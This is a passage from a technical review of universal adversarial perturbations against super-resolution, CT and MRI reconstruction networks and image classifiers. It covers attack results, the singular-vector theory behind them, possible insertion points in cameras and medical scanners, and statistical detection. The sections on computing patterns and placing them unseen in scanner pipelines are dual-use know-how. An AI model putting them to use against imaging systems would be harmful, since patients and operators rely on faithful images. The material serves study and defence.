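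Choi and colleagues cropped each photograph to its central region to match the pattern's size. Stretching the pattern instead would have kept the photograph's borders, but it would also have changed the pattern's spatial frequencies, on which the damage depends.

They ran the attack on BSD100 with the same budgets and networks as in their per-image experiments, and plotted the results without giving numerical values. At the same budget, the universal attack damaged the outputs slightly less than the per-image attack, although it changed the inputs slightly more. Averaging may explain the larger input change, because a gradient averaged over 100 images probably changes direction less between steps than the gradient of a single image, so more pixels reach the budget's limit.

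The universal perturbation again degraded the outputs of ESRGAN and 4PP-EUSR most and those of bicubic interpolation least. Choi and colleagues report the same tendency as under the per-image attack, but they do not claim that all eight networks ranked identically. For RCAN with a budget of 4, they show three photographs in which one pattern produced similar artefacts.

The main weakness of this experiment is that it tested the pattern on the same photographs used to find it, all 100 in BSD100. The pattern has thousands of adjustable values, enough to fit peculiarities of a small sample, so it could do less damage to new photographs.

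In a supplement, Choi and colleagues added the RCAN pattern to photographs from Set14, which they had not used to compute it. The enlargements still contain visible artefacts, so the pattern works beyond its sample. But the supplement has only pictures of this test, for one network, without the PSNR values needed to tell how much strength the pattern lost. Choi and colleagues measured transfer between networks only for per-image perturbations, so it is unknown whether a universal pattern computed on EDSR would damage ESRGAN's output.

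They did not test other image sizes or shifted patterns either. Shifting the pattern probably would not weaken the attack. Convolutional networks treat all positions in an image nearly alike, and the sample photographs have no content in common at any one position, so the pattern can't depend on exact alignment with the scene. Resizing an image after the pattern is added seems more likely to weaken the attack, because it blurs fine detail and shifts every frequency. Both guesses would be easy to check.

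### CT scans and unseen data

The missing test on new data has been done for computed tomography (CT). A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs a cross-section from how much each beam weakens. The raw data, called a sinogram, has fixed dimensions for a given scanner setting, so cropping is unnecessary.

Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, attacked six reconstruction methods using simulated low-dose chest scans. For each method they fitted one perturbation to 100 scans and tested it on 100 others. Two of the methods are classical, namely filtered back projection, which is a fixed formula, and total-variation minimisation. FBP-Unet is a network that cleans up the output of filtered back projection. iRadonMap learns the whole path from sinogram to image. LearnedGD and LearnedPD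 imitate a classical iterative algorithm, using a fixed number of learned steps that also take in the measured data.

The table gives the average PSNR in decibels against the true image, for a perturbation budget of 1% of the data's intensity range. The first three columns of values cover the same 100 scans.

| Method | No attack | Per-image attack | Universal attack, fitted scans | Universal attack, unseen scans |
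|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back projection | 30.37 | 25.18 | 22.87 | 23.27 |
| Total variation | 31.62 | 25.20 | 22.86 | 23.27 |
| FBP-Unet | 35.47 | 18.39 | 17.96 | 18.59 |
| iRadonMap | 33.94 | 17.98 | 15.58 | 16.29 |
| LearnedGD | 34.55 | 21.14 | 18.41 | 19.04 |
| LearnedPD | 35.73 | 9.47 | 7.19 | 7.93 |

The patterns were almost as effective on unseen scans as on the scans they were fitted to. PSNR was only 0.4 to 0.7 dB higher on the unseen scans, and about 0.2 dB of that is because those scans were slightly easier to reconstruct. LearnedPD gave the best images without an attack, but under attack its PSNR fell to 7.93 dB, by far the lowest of any method, which corresponds to a typical error of about 40% of the full brightness range. On unseen scans, PSNR fell by 15.7 to 28.0 dB for the four networks and by 7.3 and 8.6 dB for the classical methods.

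The universal pattern did more damage than the per-image perturbations for all six methods, even though a shared pattern can at best equal the strongest perturbation for each scan. The per-image searches were probably too short to find the strongest perturbations, since each took only 20 steps, while the universal search made 500 passes through its sample.

The results for filtered back projection confirm this. The method is linear, so f(y + δ) = f(y) + f(δ), and a given perturbation adds the same error to every scan. The strongest universal perturbation is therefore also the strongest per-image perturbation, and two thorough searches would have produced nearly equal results. The gap of 2.3 dB must come almost entirely from the shorter search. Because the searches were unequal, the table can't be used to measure how much weaker an attack becomes when it uses one perturbation for all images.

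Gandikota and colleagues also tested each universal pattern on the other five methods, using unseen scans and a budget of 5%. The iRadonMap pattern reduced them to between 7.4 and 13.0 dB. The pattern for LearnedPD, the most fragile of the six methods, was the least effective against the others, leaving them at between 19.5 and 23.5 dB.

The pattern computed on filtered back projection reduced the four networks' reconstructions to between 7.7 and 10.6 dB. An attacker who knows only the scanner's geometry and a textbook formula could therefore badly degrade a network's output without access to the network. However, the perturbation budget was large, and any noise of that size would probably cause some of this damage.

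### How many sample images are enough

One hundred scans may have been enough because chest scans resemble one another. Photographs vary more, and sample size can matter a great deal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of unseen images using 500 sample photographs, fewer than one per class, and on 78.9% using 10,000.

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of computing universal patterns for ImageNet classifiers from samples of 10,000 and 500 photographs. The ordinary method raises the average classification error of a fixed network, much as Choi and colleagues raise the average distance between outputs. A pattern computed this way from 10,000 photographs fooled ResNet-152 on 90.3% of unseen images, but one computed from 500 fooled it on only 18.9%.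 For VGG-19, the rate fell from 92.9% to 65.5%.

Their own method deliberately makes the search harder. Before each update of the pattern, it slightly adjusts the network's weights and the sample images so that the network classifies those images more securely. The pattern then has to work on many slightly different networks and images, so it can't depend on quirks of one network or a few photographs. With 500 photographs, the resulting patterns fooled ResNet-152 on 83.9% of unseen images and VGG-19 on 96.6%. More sample images helped, but the gains eventually levelled off.

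Such figures depend heavily on the implementation. When Zhang, Xu and their co-authors ran the 2016 algorithm themselves with 500 photographs, it fooled GoogLeNet on only 15.9% of images, about half the rate its inventors had reported.

The range of images a pattern has to cover also matters. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* tested one pattern for each tissue class and one for all classes against networks that classify tissue images. The class patterns cut accuracy on their own class from 97.37% to 1.42% on the fitted images, but only to 29.80% on unseen ones. The pattern for all classes left accuracy at 14.10% on fitted images and 12.27% on unseen ones, so it showed no sign of overfitting. It was presumably also fitted to more images than any class pattern, which may account for part of the difference.

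Choi and colleagues' sample of 100 photographs is small by these standards. But a super-resolution network works on local texture and doesn't have to tell 1,000 classes apart, so a small sample may represent its inputs better than it would a classifier's. The Set14 pictures support this, but testing it properly would require measuring PSNR on a few hundred photographs that weren't used in the search.

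### Where universal attacks are missing

There seems to be no published universal attack on a trained MRI reconstruction model. Morshuis et al. and Buğday et al. compute a new perturbation for every scan. In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) found that classifiers for skin cancer, diabetic eye disease and pneumonia were vulnerable to universal attacks. MRI reconstruction may be a harder target because the receiver coils and the choice of skipped frequencies can differ between scans. Any part of the perturbation at a skipped frequency has no effect.

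Denoising and deblurring networks also appear to be untested. *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (2024) covers how perturbations transfer between denoising networks, but defines each perturbation for one noisy input. For deblurring, Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring*, computed a separate perturbation for each image, and some of their results would be hard to reproduce with a fixed pattern. With a budget of 4 grey levels, they made the network MPRNet turn blurred photographs of faces into other pictures they had chosen. Its outputs averaged 26.80 dB against the chosen picture and 9.77 dB against the true one.

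Two of the other networks in that experiment receive a description of the blur along with the image. The perturbations for these two visibly contained the source picture, and a single fixed pattern cannot contain the source picture for every image. This suggests that replacing a whole picture requires a per-image search, but the evidence is weak because the attack worked much less well on these two networks.

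In super-resolution, the 2019 experiment still seems to be the only published measurement of a universal input perturbation. In recent work, the attack on arbitrary-scale models by Huang and colleagues and *RefSR-Adv* both optimise for each image, while Duba-Sullivan and colleagues build the attack into the weights. An attacker could also put a universal pattern into the training images instead of the input. Huang and colleagues remarked in 2025 that attacks on super-resolution still lacked comprehensive study, and this is especially true of universal attacks.

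### Where a fixed pattern could sit

*Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) calls precomputed patterns a convenient way to fool models "on-the-fly". The improved 2025 search took over two hours for one classifier, but Zhang and colleagues consider this time negligible because the pattern can be reused on any number of images.

A device or program that applies the pattern therefore doesn't need the model or a graphics processor. In principle, the pattern could be placed anywhere that every image passes through, including the lens, the sensor or the processing software. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues thought universal patterns would be fairly easy to use in real environments, and they perturbed photographs from a phone camera as well as ImageNet images. The experiments on super-resolution and CT added the pattern digitally to finished data, so what follows about placement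 is inference.

Processing software matches those experiments most closely, because a program that runs just before the reconstruction model can add the computed perturbation exactly to an image of known size.

A sensor also has a fixed size, and it already adds a faint fixed pattern to every image because its pixels are not perfectly alike. However, cameras usually adjust colours, reduce noise and compress the picture before any other processing. A pattern that enters at the sensor would have to survive these steps, and noise reduction in particular tends to remove faint, fine detail.

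The lens looks like the worst place to add the perturbation. Marks on a lens are far out of focus, so they darken or tint broad areas of the picture and cannot produce the pixel-sized detail, or high spatial frequencies, that an attack on super-resolution relies on. They also block part of the light instead of adding a fixed amount to each pixel, so their effect depends on the brightness of the scene. Deblurring models, which are weak at low frequencies, might be easier to attack through a lens.

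A fixed pattern suits a medical scanner well because the scanner produces data in a fixed format for each protocol, but the attacker would need access to the scanner's system. *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, a review, plays down the threat to clinical MRI because these systems are typically closed and require a password. As with a per-image attack, someone who did gain access would probably find it simpler to alter the finished images. Unlike replacing the reconstruction model, adding a fixed pattern would leave the weights unchanged, so comparing them with the manufacturer's copy would not reveal the attack.

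## Why a shared perturbation works, and how much strength it loses

Choi and colleagues found that a single perturbation applied to all photographs did only slightly less damage than a separate perturbation for each. This was not guaranteed, because a perturbation tuned to one photograph might do nothing to another. For small perturbations, linear algebra shows how large the difference in damage can be and what a small difference implies about the network.

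### The gap to first order

Near image i, the Jacobian Jᵢ of the reconstruction model gives the change in the output:

f(yᵢ + δ) − f(yᵢ) ≈ Jᵢδ

The squared damage is therefore ‖Jᵢδ‖² = δᵀJᵢᵀJᵢδ. The most damaging perturbation of Euclidean norm ε points along the top right singular vector of Jᵢ, the input direction that the model amplifies most. If the model amplifies this direction by a factor of σᵢ, the squared damage is ε²σᵢ².

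A universal attacker maximises the average over K images:

(1/K) · Σᵢ ‖Jᵢδ‖² = δᵀMδ, where M = (1/K) · Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ

The best universal perturbation is the top eigenvector of M, and its average squared damage is ε²λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. (Choi and colleagues averaged unsquared distances, which have no such neat solution but give less weight to the images that are easiest to damage.) The share of strength that survives is the ratio

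R = λ / ((1/K) · Σᵢ σᵢ²)

R is at most 1, because a shared perturbation can at best match the per-image ones, and it equals 1 only if all images share a top direction. R is also at least 1/K, because the attacker can always use the best perturbation for the most vulnerable image. That yields an average of at least 1/K times the largest σᵢ², and the largest σᵢ² is at least the average one. R equals 1/K if each image amplifies only one direction, the amplification is equally strong for every image, and the directions are orthogonal.

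These two bounds hold for any norm and any budget, since they only compare maxima. The eigenvector solution needs the first-order approximation and the Euclidean norm.

In a made-up example with two images and two input directions, suppose the model amplifies one direction by a factor of 10 and the perpendicular direction by a factor of 1, but the strong direction differs between the images. Each image's own best perturbation does squared damage of 100ε². The best shared perturbation points halfway between the two strong directions.

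| Angle between strong directions | Average squared damage, shared perturbation | R | Loss in decibels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 93.4 | 0.93 | 0.3 |
| 60° | 75.3 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| 90° | 50.5 | 0.51 | 3.0 |

When two images' best directions are 30° apart, the shared perturbation is only 15° from each, and the squared cosine of 15° is 0.93. By the same rule, if the strong directions of a thousand images all lie within 30° of a common direction, R is at least about 0.75.

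At 90°, the average damage is 50.5 in every direction. The attacker can do 50.5 to both images, or 100 to one and 1 to the other, so the average doesn't show how evenly the damage is split.

With 100 images whose strong directions are all at right angles, the same amplification factors give an R of about 0.02, a loss of 17 dB. Choi and colleagues saw only a slight loss on 100 photographs, so their networks probably amplify much the same directions in most photographs. The top direction can still differ between images. If a network amplifies hundreds of directions almost equally, the attacker needs only one that is strong for every image.

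### Methods with one Jacobian

A linear method, such as filtered back projection in CT, has the same Jacobian for every image, so R is exactly 1 and the universal and per-image attacks have the same solution.

Bicubic interpolation is a simple case because each output pixel is a weighted sum of 16 input pixels, with weights that depend only on the pixel's position. A given perturbation therefore changes the output in the same way on every image, except that clipping weakens it slightly on some photographs. A per-image attacker can reduce this loss by choosing between δ and −δ, which do equal damage to a linear method before clipping.

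The weights are also why bicubic interpolation resists both attacks. They sum to 1, and a few are slightly negative, so an output pixel can change by at most 1.6 to 1.9 times the budget, depending on the version of the formula. With a budget of 8, the change is at most about 15 grey levels, which keeps the output's PSNR above 24 dB. The per-image attack on BSD100 pushed seven of the eight networks below 24 dB.

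Linearity does not make a method robust. Conventional MRI methods can fail badly under attack, and some of them are linear once the receiver coil sensitivities are known. Those sensitivities vary from patient to patient, so even for these linear methods, one perturbation may not work on every scan.

### The same filters everywhere

Trained networks are nonlinear, so their Jacobians change from image to image. But a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in every image, which limits how much its Jacobian can change.

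Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, analysed stacks of convolutional layers without activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. A regular wave passes through a filter as the same wave, with a different strength and phase. The stack therefore amplifies each wave by its own fixed factor, which also depends on the mix of colours, and the directions it amplifies most are single waves. They proved that this still holds with normalisation layers and with a skip connection, which adds the input to the output. Layers that shrink the image combine a few waves. The proofs treat the image as if its opposite edges were joined, so no wave meets a border.

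The analysis did not cover networks that enlarge images, but the argument seems to carry over. If a network enlarges an image four times, shifting the input by one pixel shifts the output by four and leaves the size of the error unchanged. Without activation functions, JᵀJ is therefore unaffected by shifts of the input, so waves are its eigenvectors. This also supports the guess that shifting a universal pattern would not weaken it, because a shifted wave differs only in phase.

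In a real network, activation functions switch parts of the computation on and off depending on the image, which could stop a shared direction from working across images. Tsuzuku and Sato tested this on classifiers by adding the same wave to every image. On ImageNet, one wave with a budget of 10 changed 34.6% to 49.7% of the labels across four networks. Random noise with the same budget changed 8.2% to 11.5%, and the best precomputed universal patterns from 2016 changed 45.5% to 64.8%. Those patterns had more than 150,000 adjustable values, while a wave has only its frequency, so much of their strength seems to come from a simple structure.

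Two controls suggest that convolution causes the sensitivity to particular frequencies. Altering a single pixel by the full range changed almost no labels, so the networks were not sensitive to every change. A network without convolutions, trained on the smaller datasets, mostly showed no special sensitivity to any frequency.

The ImageNet classifiers were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, whereas super-resolution networks are most vulnerable at high ones, probably because of their task. If blurring and shrinking a photograph reduces a frequency to a quarter of its strength, a super-resolution network that fully restores it multiplies it by four, along with any perturbation at that frequency. The network learns this amplification from every training image, so high-frequency perturbations should be effective on most photographs.

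This is an inference from how the networks work, and it could be partly wrong. A network could sharpen only where it finds edges or texture and leave a smooth sky alone, in which case the most vulnerable places would vary with the image content. The vulnerability index of Choi and colleagues measures how steep the loss is but not in which direction, so it cannot test the inference. Because the index was designed for classifiers, they take its success as a sign that attacks on classifiers and on super-resolution share a mechanism. Comparing the top singular vectors of Jᵢ across a few hundred photographs would be a more direct test.

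### Attacks built from singular vectors

The derivation above is also a recipe. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used it against image classifiers. They chose a hidden layer, stacked its Jacobians for a small batch of images into one tall matrix J, and looked for the perturbation that changes the layer most:

maximise ‖Jδ‖_q over all δ with ‖δ‖_p = 1

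The solution is the (p, q)-singular vector of J. When p = q = 2, this is the top eigenvector of M for that layer. They set p to infinity to match a limit on each pixel, and usually set q to 10, which gives most weight to the largest changes in the layer.

For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, J would take up roughly 30 terabytes, but the power method avoids storing it. The method starts from a random perturbation, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result to the permitted size, and repeats. The strongest direction gradually dominates the result. Automatic differentiation can compute both products. For p = ∞ and q = 2, each round keeps only the signs of Mδ, so the method closely resembles a linearised version of the universal search that Choi and colleagues used.

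With 64 photographs and a budget of 10, the best patterns changed 52% of the labels for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet50, measured on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. With only 16 photographs, the figure for VGG-19 was already 56%, and using more hardly helped. When Khrulkov and Oseledets ran the 2016 algorithm with 128 photographs, it changed only about 20% of the labels.

The top direction settles with a batch of only 16 photographs, which suggests that early layers amplify similar patterns whatever the photograph shows. If each photograph had its own strong directions, we could learn little about the other 50,000 from those 16. Khrulkov and Oseledets think these patterns disrupt edge detection, which most image networks learn. That would also explain why the VGG-19 pattern changed more labels on VGG-16 and ResNet50 (60% and 47%) than the patterns computed on those networks did.

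Amplification in a hidden layer only roughly predicts label errors, however. Of the four VGG-16 layers they tabulate, the last had more than five times the singular value of the first, but its pattern fooled the network slightly less often. VGG-16 also had larger singular values than VGG-19 at all four layers but was no easier to fool, which does not fit their suggestion that networks with larger singular values are easier to fool. This problem does not arise for a reconstruction model if the attacker uses the Jacobian of its final output, because the damage is the change in that output.

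Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, added a limit on how many pixels the pattern may change. After each round of the power method, their version keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero. It reduces the number of entries it keeps gradually, because cutting too many at once can spoil the search. They fitted the patterns to 256 photographs and let each pattern alter 5% of the pixels.

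| Network | Labels changed, sparse pattern | Labels changed, dense pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.84% | 35.93% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.11% | 34.25% |
| ViT | 52.50% | 26.01% |
| EfficientNetB3 | 15.22% | 13.49% |

These figures do not show that sparse patterns are stronger for the same budget, because the dense patterns could change each pixel by at most 10 grey levels, while the sparse ones could change theirs by the full range. Before clipping, full changes to 5% of the values give a root mean squared change of 57 grey levels. To match the dense pattern's success on four of the networks, the sparse attack had to change between 0.27% and 0.56% of the pixels. By the same measure, that is 13 to 19 grey levels, which is still more than the dense pattern's maximum of 10.

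The pattern for ViT, a vision transformer, adds some support for the idea that a network's structure creates directions shared across images. ViT cuts every image into square patches on a fixed grid, and the altered pixels formed a nearly regular grid along the joins between patches. This pattern reflects how the network divides images rather than what the photographs show.

Both attacks were tested on classifiers, so their results are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a super-resolution model. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) does provide some evidence that the first-order approach extends to networks that output images. It used the approach to compute adversarial perturbations for autoencoders, which compress and rebuild an image, and for a network that colours black-and-white photographs.

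### Beyond small perturbations

To first order, doubling the budget doubles the error and lowers the output's PSNR by 6 dB. This growth soon slows because pixel values are bounded by black and white. With a budget of 8, ESRGAN's typical error under a per-image attack is already a third of the full range. Once the per-image attack can barely increase the error further, a larger budget can let a universal attack catch up, and R rises even if the strong directions have little in common.

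The gap can also widen because a per-image search recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can adjust as one image's Jacobian changes with the growing perturbation. A universal search has to find one perturbation for K images whose Jacobians change differently. First-order theory predicts neither effect. It also misses perturbations in the null space of the Jacobian, where Jᵢδ = 0 but higher-order terms still change the output. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) recommends a higher-order analysis for such cases.

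The argument for shared directions should be weakest for networks whose processing depends heavily on the input. In a reference-based super-resolution model, for instance, the path from an input pixel to an output pixel differs with every pair of images, and an MRI model's Jacobian changes with the coils and the skipped frequencies. But a universal pattern can still work when the processing depends somewhat on the input. RCAN, which uses attention to reweight its features for each image, is vulnerable to one.

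### When a classifier reads the output

Squared error is the wrong measure if the attacker wants a downstream classifier to mislabel the image. The label changes only when the image crosses the classifier's decision boundary, the surface between two classes, so a shared perturbation with an R of 0.5 might change nearly every label or none.

In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) show that success against a two-class classifier depends instead on the margin and on how well the gradients of different images line up. The margin is the classifier's output divided by the length of its gradient, which approximates the distance to the boundary. They scale every gradient to length 1 and take the top eigenvectors of the resulting covariance matrix, which plays the role of M here. If one eigenvector accounts for 90% of the total, at least 87% of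 images have a gradient with a component of 0.5 or more along it, in either direction. Their lower bound on the fooling rate then depends on how many images have a small enough margin. The bound gives a theoretical reason for the success of the singular-vector attacks, but it assumes the attacker can choose between δ and −δ for each image, which a strictly universal attack cannot do.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) argues that aligned gradients are not enough to explain how vulnerable deep classifiers are, and compares two models of the decision boundary.

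In the first, the boundary near each image is flat. The shortest perturbation that changes the label then runs at right angles to the boundary, along its normal. If the normals for all images lie in a space of m dimensions and every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, there is a direction of norm at most

√(e·m) / δ₀

that changes the label of all but a fraction δ₀ of the images, again with a free choice of sign. (Here e is the constant 2.718.) For a linear classifier, m is the number of classes minus one. With 10 classes and δ₀ = 0.2, the formula gives about 25 times the shortest distance, and with 1,000 classes about 260. For comparison, random noise needs a norm of the order of √d, where d is the number of pixel values, and √d is about 390 for a standard ImageNet photograph. In deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, so this guarantee is too weak to account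 for the small patterns that attackers actually find.

In the second model, the boundary curves around the image. Suppose the label is correct inside a circle of radius 5, and the image is at distance 1 from the edge. Moving parallel to the nearest part of the edge leaves the circle after a distance of 3, whereas moving parallel to a straight edge would never cross it. Moving the opposite way works equally well, so the perturbation's sign no longer matters, and images whose normals differ completely can share a perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prove that if the boundary curves this way for most images along most directions of some m-dimensional subspace, a small universal perturbation exists, and that it gets smaller as the curvature increases.

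They tested this on LeNet, a small network, using the 32 × 32 photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. From 100 images they computed the directions of greatest average curvature, then drew random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions. The vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of unseen images, with a fifth of the norm that random noise would need. That is about as good as the 2016 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. Vectors from the subspace of normals did clearly worse. The universal patterns from the 2016 algorithm also pointed along strongly curved directions, although that algorithm does not explicitly use curvature.

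Later work supports the connection. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports that different images largely share the curved directions, and according to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), most of the energy of universal perturbations lies in those directions. The 2020 paper also cautions that an image's distance from the boundary determines how easily a classifier can be fooled on it, and that a curved boundary is not necessarily closer than a flat one. Dohmatob and colleagues object that the curvature conditions are hard to check in practice because they refer to each image's nearest boundary point.

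The singular-vector results are compatible with the curvature account, even though they use no curvature. Khrulkov and Oseledets linearise an early layer and leave the rest of the network nonlinear, so a large change in that layer can still cross a curved boundary further on. The test on LeNet's normals used much less information, a single direction per image. It shows that those normals are a poor source of universal patterns, but it does not rule out other first-order methods.

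When a classifier follows the reconstruction model, both parts of the theory apply in turn. The reconstruction model has to amplify the shared perturbation in most images, and the resulting texture has to move those images across a decision boundary of the classifier. A perturbation that ruins the picture may do this simply because it changes the image so much. One that leaves the picture looking normal can change it much less, and a high R for the reconstruction model alone does not show that such a perturbation exists.

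## How each kind of attack is noticed

A universal perturbation and a per-image perturbation with the same budget look much alike in a single picture. They differ more in the errors they cause over weeks of use, and most in the statistical traces they leave across many images.

### What a person sees in one image

Norms and PSNR measure the size of a change but not its shape or position. In a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, brightening every value by 5 grey levels gives a PSNR of 34.2 dB, and hardly anyone would notice without the original for comparison. Turning 20 neighbouring black pixels white gives 34.0 dB but leaves an obvious speck. Both changes are within the Euclidean norm limit of 2,000 used in the first universal attacks, and both exceed the 30 dB threshold for treating images as visually identical.

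A limit on how much each pixel value can change rules out the speck, but some patterns within the limit are still easier to see than others. Faint stripes stand out in a clear sky, but the texture of grass masks them. A per-image search could in principle concentrate its changes in the textured parts of a photograph, though the gradient-sign search doesn't, because it changes every pixel by the same amount. A universal pattern can't be concentrated in this way because the textured parts are in different places in different photographs.

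A change too faint to see in the input can still leave conspicuous texture in the output, partly because the network amplifies it. Enlargement also makes the pattern coarser and therefore easier to see. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next repeat every 2 pixels in the low-resolution image, but every 8 pixels after a fourfold enlargement. Bicubic interpolation also widens the stripes, but doesn't amplify them much. This fits Huang and colleagues' study, in which viewers usually preferred the clean image after enlargement but not before.

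PSNR can also stay high despite serious damage to a small area. In an 8-bit, 320 × 320 pixel image, an error of 60 grey levels across a 20 × 20 pixel patch leaves the PSNR at 36.7 dB. An attack on one region of a scan, like the one by Morshuis and colleagues, could therefore have little effect on the PSNR.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small neighbourhoods, and equals 1 for identical images. It is closer to human judgement than PSNR but has the same weakness, because it averages the neighbourhood scores into one number. In the experiments of Buğday and colleagues, the average SSIM between clean and attacked zero-filled images rounded to 1.00 for every combination of model and data. Between the reconstructions made from those clean and attacked inputs, it ranged from 0.98 for the E2E-VarNet to 0.68 for the U-Net, both on brain scans.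 Even a score of 0.98 does not guarantee that an attack was harmless, since both models sometimes drew brain folds that did not exist.

The perturbations seemed easier to spot in single-coil scans than in multi-coil ones. Buğday and colleagues suggest that an attacker can spread the change more thinly across several coils. This difference may hardly matter in a hospital, because a radiologist looks at the finished scan, not the zero-filled image. The radiologist also has no clean reconstruction to compare it with, so they may be suspicious of a strange grain but not of a plausible false fold.

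### What users notice over time

A universal pattern damages nearly every image that carries it. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) notes that this "easily catches the attention of the users", because images of every class get wrong labels. The strongest method in the survey's comparison changed between 90.2% and 97.4% of the labels on five classifiers, so anyone who looked at a few results would know that something was wrong.

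A milder universal attack takes only slightly longer to notice. Suppose a classifier normally mislabels 10% of images, and a universal pattern raises this to 40%. If an operator checks 20 images, about 8 will be mislabeled instead of the usual 2, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

Suppose an attacker perturbs one image in a thousand, each with its own perturbation. The error rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. The operator would have to check about 810,000 images to distinguish this rise from chance at three standard deviations. An attacker who needs only one wrong diagnosis adds a single error, which the operator cannot detect from the error rate.

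Reconstructed images have no labels to check, but people notice when similar artefacts appear in many images. Repeated artefacts, like those from the universal pattern for RCAN, suggest a faulty system, while a single spoiled image could just as well be a bad photograph.

Operators also need to know how the system performs without the pattern. If the pattern was present from the system's first day of use, they may blame the poor results on a weak model. Counting errors by class could help, because universal patterns do not harm all classes equally, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. The survey considers patterns that affect only chosen classes stealthier and possibly more dangerous.

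The difference between the two kinds of attack depends partly on where the universal pattern enters. A pattern in a camera's sensor affects every picture the camera takes. If software adds the pattern to only a few selected images, errors are as rare as under a per-image attack. The statistical traces still differ, because those images share a pattern.

### One image, two images, twenty-five images

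A statistical test usually starts by removing the scene. The defender runs a denoising filter over the image and subtracts the result, which leaves a residual of noise and fine detail. In the simplest model, the residual at pixel i is

rᵢ = δᵢ + nᵢ

where δ is the perturbation, if there is one, and n is noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 5 grey levels, and independent from pixel to pixel. Suppose also that the image has N = 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels and that the perturbation has a root-mean-square size of 1 grey level. At any one pixel, the perturbation is then only a fifth as large as the noise.

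If the defender knows the pattern, the best test is to correlate it with the residual:

C = Σᵢ δᵢrᵢ

On clean images, C averages zero with a standard deviation of σ‖δ‖. On attacked images, it averages ‖δ‖². The separation between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

‖δ‖ / σ = 256 / 5 ≈ 51

so errors would be practically impossible.

If the defender does not know the pattern, only the total energy of the residual is left to test:

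E = Σᵢ rᵢ²

On clean images, E averages Nσ² with a standard deviation of σ²√(2N). The perturbation adds about ‖δ‖², so the separation is

‖δ‖² / (σ²√(2N)) = 65,536 / (25 × 362) ≈ 7

Seven standard deviations would be more than enough to detect the perturbation if the defender knew σ exactly. But the perturbation raises the average energy per pixel by only 4%, from 25 to 26, as would an increase in σ from 5 to 5.1 grey levels. The test therefore works only if the defender knows the noise variance of that particular image to much better than 4%.

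With a second image that has the same pattern, the defender can multiply the two residuals pixel by pixel and add up the products. On clean images, the sum averages zero at any noise level, with a standard deviation of σ²√N, or 6,400. If both images carry the pattern, it averages 65,536, about 10 standard deviations higher. The defender still doesn't know the pattern, but no longer needs a precise value for the noise.

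With M images, the defender can average the residuals, which preserves the pattern and reduces the noise to σ/√M. After 25 images the noise is 1 grey level, the same as the pattern, and the averaged residual has a correlation of about 0.71 with the true pattern. The defender can then use this average as a template to test further images. The table gives the ideal separations in standard deviations for the perturbation above and for one that is half as strong.

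| Test | Perturbation of size 1 | Perturbation of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a known pattern, one image | 51 | 26 |
| Energy of the residual, one image | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| Correlation between two images with the same pattern | 10 | 2.6 |
| Correlation with a template from 25 other images | 36 | 11 |

Halving the perturbation's amplitude halves the separation between clean and perturbed inputs when the defender tests for a known pattern, but quarters it when the defender uses the energy test. Knowing the pattern therefore helps a defender most when perturbations are weak.

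Averaging residuals doesn't help against per-image perturbations that are unrelated to one another, because they average out along with the noise. The defender can instead add up the energies of 25 residuals, which in theory also gives a separation of 36 standard deviations. But the excess energy is still 4%, so a 4% error in the assumed noise variance spoils the test on 25 images just as it does on one.

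Per-image perturbations may still be partly related. If a network amplifies much the same directions in most photographs, separate searches could arrive at similar patterns. In ideal noise, a correlation of only 0.1 between perturbations would be detectable at about 18 standard deviations across the 300 pairs among 25 images. The perturbations could also share frequencies but not phases, so that the same wave has its crests in different places in each image. Averaging the residuals would then cancel the waves, but averaging their spectra would preserve the shared frequencies. Both kinds of similarity would be straightforward to measure on the published super-resolution attacks.

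### Why real residuals are harder

The calculation assumes white Gaussian noise, which has the same variance at every pixel, no correlation between neighbouring pixels and no structure from the scene. Real residuals violate all of these assumptions.

*On the Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019) explains that the denoising filter cannot separate noise from detail perfectly, so edges and texture leak into the residual. The residual from a photograph of foliage has far more energy than one from a photograph of a clear sky, and the difference easily exceeds 4%. The noise itself also varies. *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024) cites a study in which the camera's ISO setting, which controls its sensitivity to light, affected the noise level. A defender who receives an unfamiliar photograph is therefore unlikely to know its noise variance well enough for the energy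 test.

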